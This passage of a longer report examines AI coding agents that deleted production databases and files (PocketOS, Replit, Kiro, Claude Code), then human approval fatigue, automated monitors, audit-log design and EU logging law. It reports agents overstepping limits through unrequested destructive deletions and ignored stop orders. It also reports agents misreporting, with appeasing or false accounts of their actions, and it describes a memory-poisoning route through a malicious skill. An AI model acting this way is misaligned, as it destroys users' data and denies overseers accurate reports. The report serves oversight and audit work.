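The model generated this reply the same way it generates all its text. When Crane asked his question, the harness added it to the history, and the model produced a plausible continuation of a conversation that included the safety rules, the deletion of the database and a demand for an explanation. The model could use the earlier steps in that history, but it had no separate record of what had caused it to choose the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents can produce text to appease the user. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model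 writes while it works may not explain its actions faithfully, and an explanation written later for an angry customer deserves less trust.

Parts of the reply can still be useful if someone checks them. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and an investigator could test this by looking in Cursor's history for a step where it did. The history cannot show whether the agent "guessed" unless it wrote something like that before it acted, and even that would be only the model's own account. The claim that it broke every principle is an interpretation of the rules, and a doubtful one, because the only safety rule it quoted in full was about git.

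Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. Railway's account has a similar weakness. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but gives no evidence for this beyond the deletion itself.

An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own assistant said it had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot pointed out that the customer's screenshots marked both changes as "Discarded", so the system had never applied them. The assistant only proposes such changes, which take effect when a person deploys them. Anyone relying on the assistant's statement would have investigated a deletion that apparently never happened.

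### Replit, Kiro and the 48,000 files

Other incidents follow a similar pattern, although the evidence for them varies. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had deleted his production database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Like PocketOS's written rules, Lemkin's instruction didn't stop the agent, and Replit replaced it with a limit in software.

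The role of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in an AWS outage is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to production.

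These explanations are compatible. The permissions made the outage possible, and the agent may still have chosen the action that caused it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an agent can take a drastic step that nobody asked for, so excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent than with a tool that only runs the commands it is given.

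The third case has the weakest evidence, a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Based on that post, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's report, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to. It also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery, and other developers criticised the lack of remote backups.

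If the post was accurate, the agent didn't need to find a token because the user's own file permissions gave it enough access. The test environment looked separate from the live files, but junctions linked them. PocketOS's staging environment had a similar flaw, since a token found there gave the agent access to production.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production systems, and that these failed. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ignored an order to stop. In Cursor's defence, it is hard to tell from outside whether a shell command that sends a web request will do damage, and Cursor had no control over what the token permitted. But Cursor's software ran the command, so Cursor had the last chance to require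 a person's approval, and it should have expected customers to rely on a safeguard it sold for production systems.

Railway argues that its API worked as intended because it received a valid token and carried out the request, as other customers' automated scripts require. But Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token had more access than the work needed, and that the API lacked the undo feature the dashboard already had. Tom's Hardware read his post as an admission of some culpability. Railway deserves most of the blame for the severity of the loss, because it knew deletion was risky enough to need a 48-hour window to undo it, yet left that window out of the API that automated software uses.

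Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to assess. The model took a destructive step that nobody had requested, and Crane rejects the objection that he should have bought a better model, because he was using Anthropic's flagship. But Anthropic didn't control the token or the software that ran the command, and developers can't assume that any model will always make the right choice. Anthropic had not responded when Live Science published its article, and Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post.

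Crane leaves PocketOS out of his list of failures. The company kept a powerful token in a file that an agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway, which had warned in its documentation that deleting a volume deleted its backups. Crane says in his defence that he didn't know what the token could do, which is believable given Railway's confusing design. Still, only PocketOS could have known about all three of the token, the agent and the backups. The AI Incident Database lists it as the deployer, and IMDA holds deployers accountable for their agents' actions, however courts might divide the liability.

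IMDA also advises deployers to ask their suppliers for scoped keys, separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of what the agents do. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should find an alternative or give the agent a smaller job. By that standard, PocketOS should have kept the token off any machine where the agent ran until Railway offered one limited to managing web addresses.

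## How people supervise Claude Code in daily use

Requiring PocketOS's agent to get someone's approval before deleting the volume might have saved the database, but only if that person had read the request. The best evidence on whether people read such requests comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions and has published figures on what users approve and when they interrupt. But Anthropic is studying its own product and benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. It concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions.

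### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One is interactive use of Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic sees Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but sees the API calls only one at a time. For privacy reasons, its staff can't read the conversations, so Claude did much of the classifying, such as judging whether a person was involved.

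In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, though this minimum fell slightly afterwards. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, gives a similar figure of 55 minutes.

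Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude took around 10 actions per user prompt on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. People answering a permission prompt are therefore making the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

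Few actions seem to be dangerous. In the API sample, Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also scored risk from 1 to 10 and found that the vast majority of actions were low-risk, but gave no percentage for risky ones. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

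These figures describe many companies' agents, so Claude Code's own rate may differ. If 0.8% of its actions were also irreversible, a user would encounter an irreversible action about once every 12 prompts. At that rate, someone could check each one properly, and they would happen often enough to need attention.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

| Form of supervision | What it can catch | What it can miss |
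|---|---|---|
| **Approving each action** | A harmful command before it runs | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| **Stepping in during the work** | A misunderstanding, a poor approach or a stuck agent | Anything that happens too fast, or while nobody is watching |
| **Reviewing afterwards** | Errors in the finished work and patterns across many actions | Effects outside the work under review; it also comes too late for irreversible actions |

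The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so only requiring approval beforehand would have helped. Anthropic found that people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and that 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People mostly interrupt for reasons other than stopping a dangerous action, which is not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists.

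Most corrections come after the agent has finished. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back on completed work after roughly 46% of prompts, and including interruptions raised the figure only to 50.2%. Correcting work afterwards suits software because developers can usually test code and undo changes.

But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent can do things that don't appear in the code. A reviewer could have read every line the PocketOS agent wrote without learning that the database was gone. Reviewers can also miss errors in the code itself. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review.

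Agents also produce more than people have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A single agent's history keeps the evidence in one place, but it can still be too long to read in full.

Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that it did this more often on complex tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* found that it rarely asked for clarification, at a rate of about 3%. These findings are compatible because interruptions are also rare. However, an agent won't ask when it is wrong but registers no uncertainty.

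### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were approving 93% of requests at the time. By August they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

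A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests before approving them. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will still approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Still, human approval failed too often on an obvious danger to be an organisation's main protection.

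An example shows why asking people to be more careful is unlikely to work. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is dangerous, which makes five dangerous requests in a working week. Reading a request carefully takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, while glancing at it takes three seconds and catches 13.6%. The last row assumes that the software asks about only 10 risky actions a day, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. All the numbers are invented except the 13.6%.

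| Approach | Review time per day | Dangerous requests caught per week | Missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read all 200 carefully** | 100 minutes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| **Glance at all 200** | 10 minutes | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| **Read only the 10 risky ones carefully** | 5 minutes | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When Claude Code asks for approval less often, users catch nearly as many dangerous actions as they would by carefully reading everything, in a twentieth of the time. But some dangerous actions are never shown to them, so how many they catch depends heavily on how the software chooses what to ask about.

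On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check assesses each action and blocks those that look risky. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that 11% of the commands would still have got through.

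### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. It can affect even people who read everything carefully, so fewer requests won't necessarily prevent it.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts worked through a dataset with a coding agent. They made four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommended a policy. A coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

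Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But when asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This is worrying because an investigator who interviewed only the analysts would get a misleading account of how they decided. The investigator would also need the agent's history, which shows what it had argued for.

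### Earned trust or declining vigilance

Experienced users may approve actions automatically because they have learned when the agent is reliable, or because they are tired of checking. Anthropic favours the first explanation, as it sees their higher interruption rate as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

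Some users seem to choose carefully when to trust Claude Code. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking every tool call when he works on live infrastructure. That article is Anthropic's marketing, though, and satisfied customers are not a representative sample of users.

The interruption figures are limited evidence of how closely people supervise Claude Code. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing a request, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users were paying less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

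The most experienced group is also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. People who didn't trust the agent would mostly have stopped using it by then.

The evidence for declining vigilance also has gaps. The paid testers became less careful within a single session, which doesn't show what happens over months. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, which would be reasonable on a test machine with nothing valuable on it but reckless on one that holds a token like PocketOS's.

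Anthropic could distinguish between the two explanations by following the same users over time. It would need to know:

- how often they catch harmless test requests that look dangerous, in their own projects, after 50 sessions and again after 750
- whether they turn approvals off mainly where the agent can do little damage, or equally often where it can reach live systems
- how often the agent causes harm on tasks of similar difficulty, with and without manual approval

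If trust is earned, users should still catch most of the test requests and keep approvals on for sensitive work. If they are becoming less vigilant, they will catch fewer and turn approvals off everywhere.

The closest published comparison covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

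For now, the experiment suggests that users who stop approving each action give up less protection than they might think, because they caught few problems that way. Nobody has yet shown that these users replace those approvals with effective monitoring.

### What Singapore recommends

IMDA advises organisations to require approval only at significant points. These include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data; and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its job. Dayos sorts its tickets in a similar way. This approach would also suit many developers, since 11 of the 21 users in the survey for *Hedwig* preferred to check in at key milestones.

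Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, because few people will read a long log before clicking a button. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. For example, it explains that one long database command makes a backup and won't change the original. This helps people who can't read the command, but they then depend on the explanation being right. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers could also be required to write down a reason before approving or rejecting, which makes it harder to click through by reflex.

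IMDA also wants organisations to check on the reviewers by tracking how long they take to respond and their override rate, which is how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. A low override rate is ambiguous for the same reason as a high approval rate. Response time is often more informative, because someone who approves a complicated command in one second can't have read it. An organisation could add occasional test requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, to find out directly what its reviewers miss.

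If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA advises blocking it by default. Automated monitors can supplement human review by checking every action and alerting someone to unusual ones. AI developers reported in 2026 that this monitoring has gaps, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

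## The Auditable Agents framework for what a record must contain

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a deployer should expect to learn about some harmful actions only after its agent has taken them. How much it can then establish depends on what its systems recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues, April 2026) specifies what a record must contain to support a firm conclusion.

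### The five parts of a verdict

An audit should end in a verdict, which the paper writes as

V = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ)

The symbol *s* stands for the action under investigation, *c* for the context in which the agent took it, ν for the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* for the responsible component or chain of components and people, and σ for the record's protection against tampering. An auditor can fill in each part only if the record has a particular property. The paper calls these properties the five dimensions of auditability and gives two measures for each.

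| Part | Dimension | Does the evidence exist? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Action recoverability | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| *c* | Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows | Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
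| ν | Policy checkability | Decidability rate: the share of policies that the record can settle | Detection latency: the time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| *r* | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility | Chain depth: the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3 | Verification cost: the time needed to check the whole record |

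A log can score well on either coverage or fidelity and very badly on the other. For example, a log that lists every tool call but omits the arguments and results has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. A log that includes 90% of the phases may be missing one step or 1,000.

Phases matter because the same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first version, that the agent rewrote it, or that a person approved the second. An auditor with only that log can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the block.

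The dimensions also depend on one another. If somebody could have altered the record, an auditor can't rely on anything in it, so the other four dimensions depend on integrity. Checking whether an agent followed a policy requires both its actions and their context. Responsibility is separate, since an auditor can know that an agent broke a rule without knowing who told it to act.

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five because each can fail while the others hold. They treat timeliness as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a constraint on the record's design. They admit they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

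A run counts as auditable if it meets the deployer's thresholds on seven of the ten measures. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how good an audit would be or how many resources it would take. The definition is hard to apply because the paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Two companies with identical logs could disagree about whether their agents are auditable.

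### A $240 refund in four logs

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 by itself and needs a manager's approval for anything above that. A customer complains about a broken lamp. The agent looks up the order, refunds $240 without asking anyone, and emails the customer. Suppose also that an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each action:

- for the lookup, the time, the requester, the order number and the data returned
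- for the refund, the time, the recipient, the amount and the approval status
- for the email, the time, the recipient, the text and whether it arrived

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions with at least one recorded field. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields present, averaged over logged actions.

| What the log contains | Action coverage | Record fidelity | Finding on the $100 rule |
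|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything except the amount** | 3/3 = 100% | (1 + ¾ + 1)/3 = 92% | Undecidable: the refund could have been $60 |
| **Everything except the approval field** | 3/3 = 100% | (1 + ¾ + 1)/3 = 92% | Undecidable: a manager could have approved it |
| **Everything** | 3/3 = 100% | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 100% | Violation |
| **Everything except the email** | 2/3 = 67% | (1 + 1)/2 = 100% | Violation |

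The log without the email has the worst coverage but still contains enough information to answer the question. The other two logs can't be used to answer it, even though they have an entry for every action and score 92% on fidelity. A deployer that looked only at those averages would think it had good records. It would notice the problem only by listing its rules and checking whether the log contained enough information to tell if each one was followed.

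With the complete log, the auditor can fill in every part of the verdict. The action is a $240 refund for the lamp, and the context is a single attempt with no request for approval. The finding is a violation. The chain of responsibility runs from the payment tool to the agent to the support team that uses it. The last part is whatever protection the log has.

Nian and colleagues turn the problem of the missing field into a short proposition. Let π be a rule, *F*(π) the set of fields needed to decide it, and *L* the record. For the refund rule, *F*(π) = {amount, approval}. If any field in *F*(π) is absent from the record of every step that could help decide the rule, then

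π(*L*) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable. The proof takes two lines. By definition, a rule is decidable only if the recorded fields of the relevant steps, put together, include everything in *F*(π). A field that appears in none of them can't appear in their union. A million more entries in the same format would therefore not help, because none of them would contain an amount either.

The definition is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. If the log without amounts showed that a manager had approved the refund, a human auditor would see that the shop had complied whatever the amount was. The formal definition still returns ⊥ because a required field is missing. The practical advice still holds, since a deployer can't know in advance which refunds an auditor could judge without the amount.

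The approval field also has to contain "none" when nobody approved the refund, because a blank could mean that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for whole phases and suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

A shop can't calculate action coverage from its log alone, because any action missing from the log is also missing from the count. It needs an independent list, such as the payment company's statement. Even when the log is complete, checking it against a rule only shows whether the agent followed that rule. An agent that refunded $100, $100 and $40 on one order would comply with a limit on each refund, so the shop would also need a rule about the total refunded per order.

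The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "Refunds above $100 need approval." The paper calls these structural policies. A rule such as "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" falls outside the framework because it needs a human auditor, who must have the text of the email to judge what the information reveals.

### Four levels of protection

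Suppose that an employee later changes $240 to $90 in the log. The paper's scale of integrity determines whether anyone could find out.

| Level | Protection | What happens to the altered entry |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | None | Nobody can detect the change |
| **1** | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | The entry stays in its place, but no cryptographic check would reveal that its contents had changed |
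| **2** | Hash-chained: each entry is linked to the one before it | The entry no longer matches its hash, and the later links fail |
| **3** | Signed: the system adds a digital signature to entries or batches | An outsider can detect the change without relying on the shop's own system |

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for entry *i* is calculated from that entry and the previous code:

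*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Changing one entry therefore breaks every link after it. Someone who controlled the entire log could hide the change by recalculating all the later codes, unless a copy of one of the original codes existed elsewhere. With signatures, that person would also need the signing key. The shop should keep the key away from the agent and from anyone whose conduct an audit might examine. A key left in a file the agent can read would be as exposed as the token at PocketOS.

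At Level 3, a signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since the system signed it, but not that the entry was accurate or complete to begin with. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether somebody altered it before it was signed.

### Before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues argue that deployers need to look for problems at three times, because different information is available at each. They call the three kinds of work detect, enforce and recover.

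Before deployment, an inspector can read the code and configuration. In the refund example, the inspector could find that the payment tool has no approval step or that the logging code drops the amount. Such faults are easy to fix at this stage, but the inspector can't yet know which refunds the agent will make.

During a run, software placed between the agent and its tools receives each call with its real arguments. It can hold a $240 refund for a manager's decision and record that decision. This is the only point where a deployer can both prevent the action and create protected evidence of it. But the software handles only calls that pass through it, and it may identify which agent made the call but not who gave the agent the task.

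Afterwards, an investigator can combine records from several organisations and learn about consequences that nobody could see at the time, such as a complaint. The payment company's statement could supply an amount that the shop failed to log. But if a manager approved the refund in conversation and nobody wrote it down, no analysis of the records will recover the approval.

*Auditable Agents* argues for keeping records as well as blocking harmful actions, because someone may still have to explain a blocked action, and an action the software allowed may turn out to be harmful. Blocking and recording also use the same information, so a deployer that builds one gets much of the other with little extra work.

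### How strong the evidence is

The paper supports each kind of work with a separate set of results. All three sets come from tools the same researchers helped build, and nobody has yet used the tools together to audit one deployed system from start to finish.

For detection, the researchers used Agent Audit, a program that scans agents' source code for security weaknesses. They ran it on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and it reported 617 findings. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

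These security findings don't directly measure whether an auditor could reconstruct a run. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit, which is plausible but indirect. The 617 findings are also better read as places to check than as confirmed defects. When Nian and colleagues scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the program, they got 680 findings, and automated triage dismissed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

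The enforcement results are more useful to a deployer. Aegis is a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. Aegis also wrote signed, hash-chained records, which meet Level 3.

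This is good evidence that checking and recording every action adds little delay, but much weaker evidence that Aegis would stop real attackers. The researchers selected the 48 attacks by hand, and even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The 8.3 milliseconds also exclude the time a person takes to answer an approval request, which is the longest part of the delay.

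For recovery, the researchers tested whether an auditor could work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text after the logs were lost. Their method slightly alters each agent's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods.

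This method is of limited use to an organisation that has lost its logs. The deployer has to set up the pattern before the agent writes the text. The pattern then identifies which agent wrote it, which is usually obvious when there is only one, but doesn't reveal which tools the agent used, the amount of a refund or whether a manager had approved it.

The paper also proposes an "Auditability Card", on which developers would answer one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. On the sample card for Aegis, the sixth answer is that Aegis has no built-in recovery. A buyer could ask for this card today, and even vague answers would be informative.

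### Agentao, a harness built to keep such records

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source harness with built-in checks, whereas Aegis adds checks to existing agents. The harness comes from researchers at institutions under China's Ministry of Public Security. When the model proposes a tool call, Agentao allows it, denies it or asks a person. A rule can depend on the tool, the arguments and the current state of the run. The shop could write its policy as a rule that allows refunds up to $100 and sends larger ones to a manager.

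Agentao also requires events to appear in a fixed order. For every call *p* that it carries out, the trace must contain a permission decision *e*(d), a start *e*(s) and an end *e*(t), with

*e*(d) ≺ *e*(s) ≺ *e*(t)

where ≺ means "comes before". The end event states whether the call succeeded or failed. A denied call still leaves a decision and a cancelled outcome. An auditor can thus find attempts that the harness stopped, including the blocked first attempts that ordinary logs often omit.

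Agentao is weaker than Aegis on integrity. Its replay log is append-only, which corresponds to Level 1, and Jin and colleagues describe no hashing or signatures. Recording a replay is also optional. Agentao redacts some information before it passes events to the surrounding application. This protects privacy but could make a rule undecidable if it removes a field the rule needs.

Jin and colleagues write that the permission system refuses a call when its authority is ambiguous, but in their published procedure, a call that matches no rule goes ahead unless its tool requires confirmation. An owner who forgets to write a rule may therefore grant permission by accident.

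In the customer-support example, the harness sends a reply automatically if its "confidence" is at least 0.9, a number the model supplies as one of the arguments. The rule is easy to check afterwards, but it tests only the model's own report. A limit on the refund amount is much sounder because the payment tool pays whatever amount is in the call, so an agent that understated the amount would also pay the customer less.

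The paper uses three worked examples to show how to build such a harness, but it has no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the harness makes the right decision.

### What one agent makes easier, and what stays hard

With one agent, the auditor has a single history to read and usually a short chain of responsibility to trace, as in the refund example. The auditor doesn't have to reconstruct how a task passed between agents, a problem Nian and colleagues regard as largely unsolved. But events before the run or outside the harness can still influence what the agent does.

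Stored memory is the most serious example. Suppose a customer writes to the shop's agent on Monday that managers have pre-approved all refunds for loyal customers, and the agent saves this as a note. On Friday, it reads the note and pays someone else $240. Friday's log can be complete and correctly signed, and it will clearly show the violation. But the source of the false belief is in Monday's log, which the shop may have deleted or may not think to read.

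In their scan of OpenClaw, the researchers found a way this problem could arise. One add-on skill told the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. A malicious skill could use that file to keep affecting the agent long after the user had stopped using the skill. Nian and colleagues also cite research in which information from one user of a shared agent affected its work for another, with no attacker involved.

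The log should therefore record each write to memory as an action, with the time, the new text and the source that prompted it. It should also record which notes the agent read before each decision. Agentao partly supports this by separating memories that belong to a user from those that belong to a project, and by using a visible formula to select which ones to retrieve. These features help an auditor see why the agent retrieved a note, but not whether the note was true.

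If the supplier replaces the model in June, an investigator who reruns a conversation from May may get a different result. The log therefore needs to record the exact versions of the model, instructions and tool definitions. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the investigator could still establish what the agent did, but couldn't test whether it would do the same again.

A model's written reasoning also isn't a complete record of what caused its actions, because it can leave out things that influenced them and include reasons that had little effect.

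Tools from other companies also limit the record. The shop's harness can log what it sent to the payment company and what came back, but it can't log what happened in between. The scan of OpenClaw found a skill with instructions to download a program and run it immediately. A log would show the command, but the program could then do things that the harness never recorded. The shop can reduce the risk by allowing only fixed versions of tools it has reviewed, and by asking suppliers for their logs.

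Keeping a complete log conflicts with protecting privacy. If an auditor can reconstruct every email from the log, the log is a second store of customers' personal data that the shop must protect. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

One solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. The shop could then delete a customer's messages on schedule without disturbing the rest of the log, although an auditor could not read them afterwards. Checking the refund rule requires only the amount and the approval, which the shop could keep for longer than the text of the complaint. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and similar methods but don't establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

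### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and report serious incidents. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

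These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

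A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change, which could matter a great deal for systems whose models change every few months.

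The Act and the framework have different strengths:

| Question | *Auditable Agents* | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Which systems?** | Any agent that acts through tools | High-risk systems only |
| **Which fields?** | Whatever the deployer's rules need | Events relevant to broad purposes, with a specific list only for remote biometric identification |
| **Protection against tampering** | Four levels, with the minimum left to the deployer | None specified in Articles 12, 19 and 26 |
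| **How long to keep logs** | Not specified | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| **Who keeps them?** | Not specified | Providers and deployers, for the logs each controls |

Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to identify people in a crowd. They include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must decide which events are "relevant". They could log thousands of events and still omit a field that an investigator later needs.

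Technical standards could fill this gap, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI has appeared, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't show whether people understood their roles or actually exercised oversight. In the refund example, the approval field might name a manager who clicked "approve" without reading the request, and the shop would still comply with the framework.

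The shop's agent, like most coding agents and internal IT assistants, would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so their deployers will mostly have to choose which fields to record and how long to keep them. The Act's six-month minimum is a sensible one to borrow, since a customer may take months to dispute a refund. Claude Code deletes helpers' transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for that.

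## Air Canada's chatbot, OpenAI's Medicare breach and who answers in law

Records can show what an agent did, but the law determines whether anyone has to pay for the harm or report it. Courts have had few chances to apply the law to agents that take actions. The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions. The breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 involved an agent that took actions, and it has led to inquiries and proposals for new laws.

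### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

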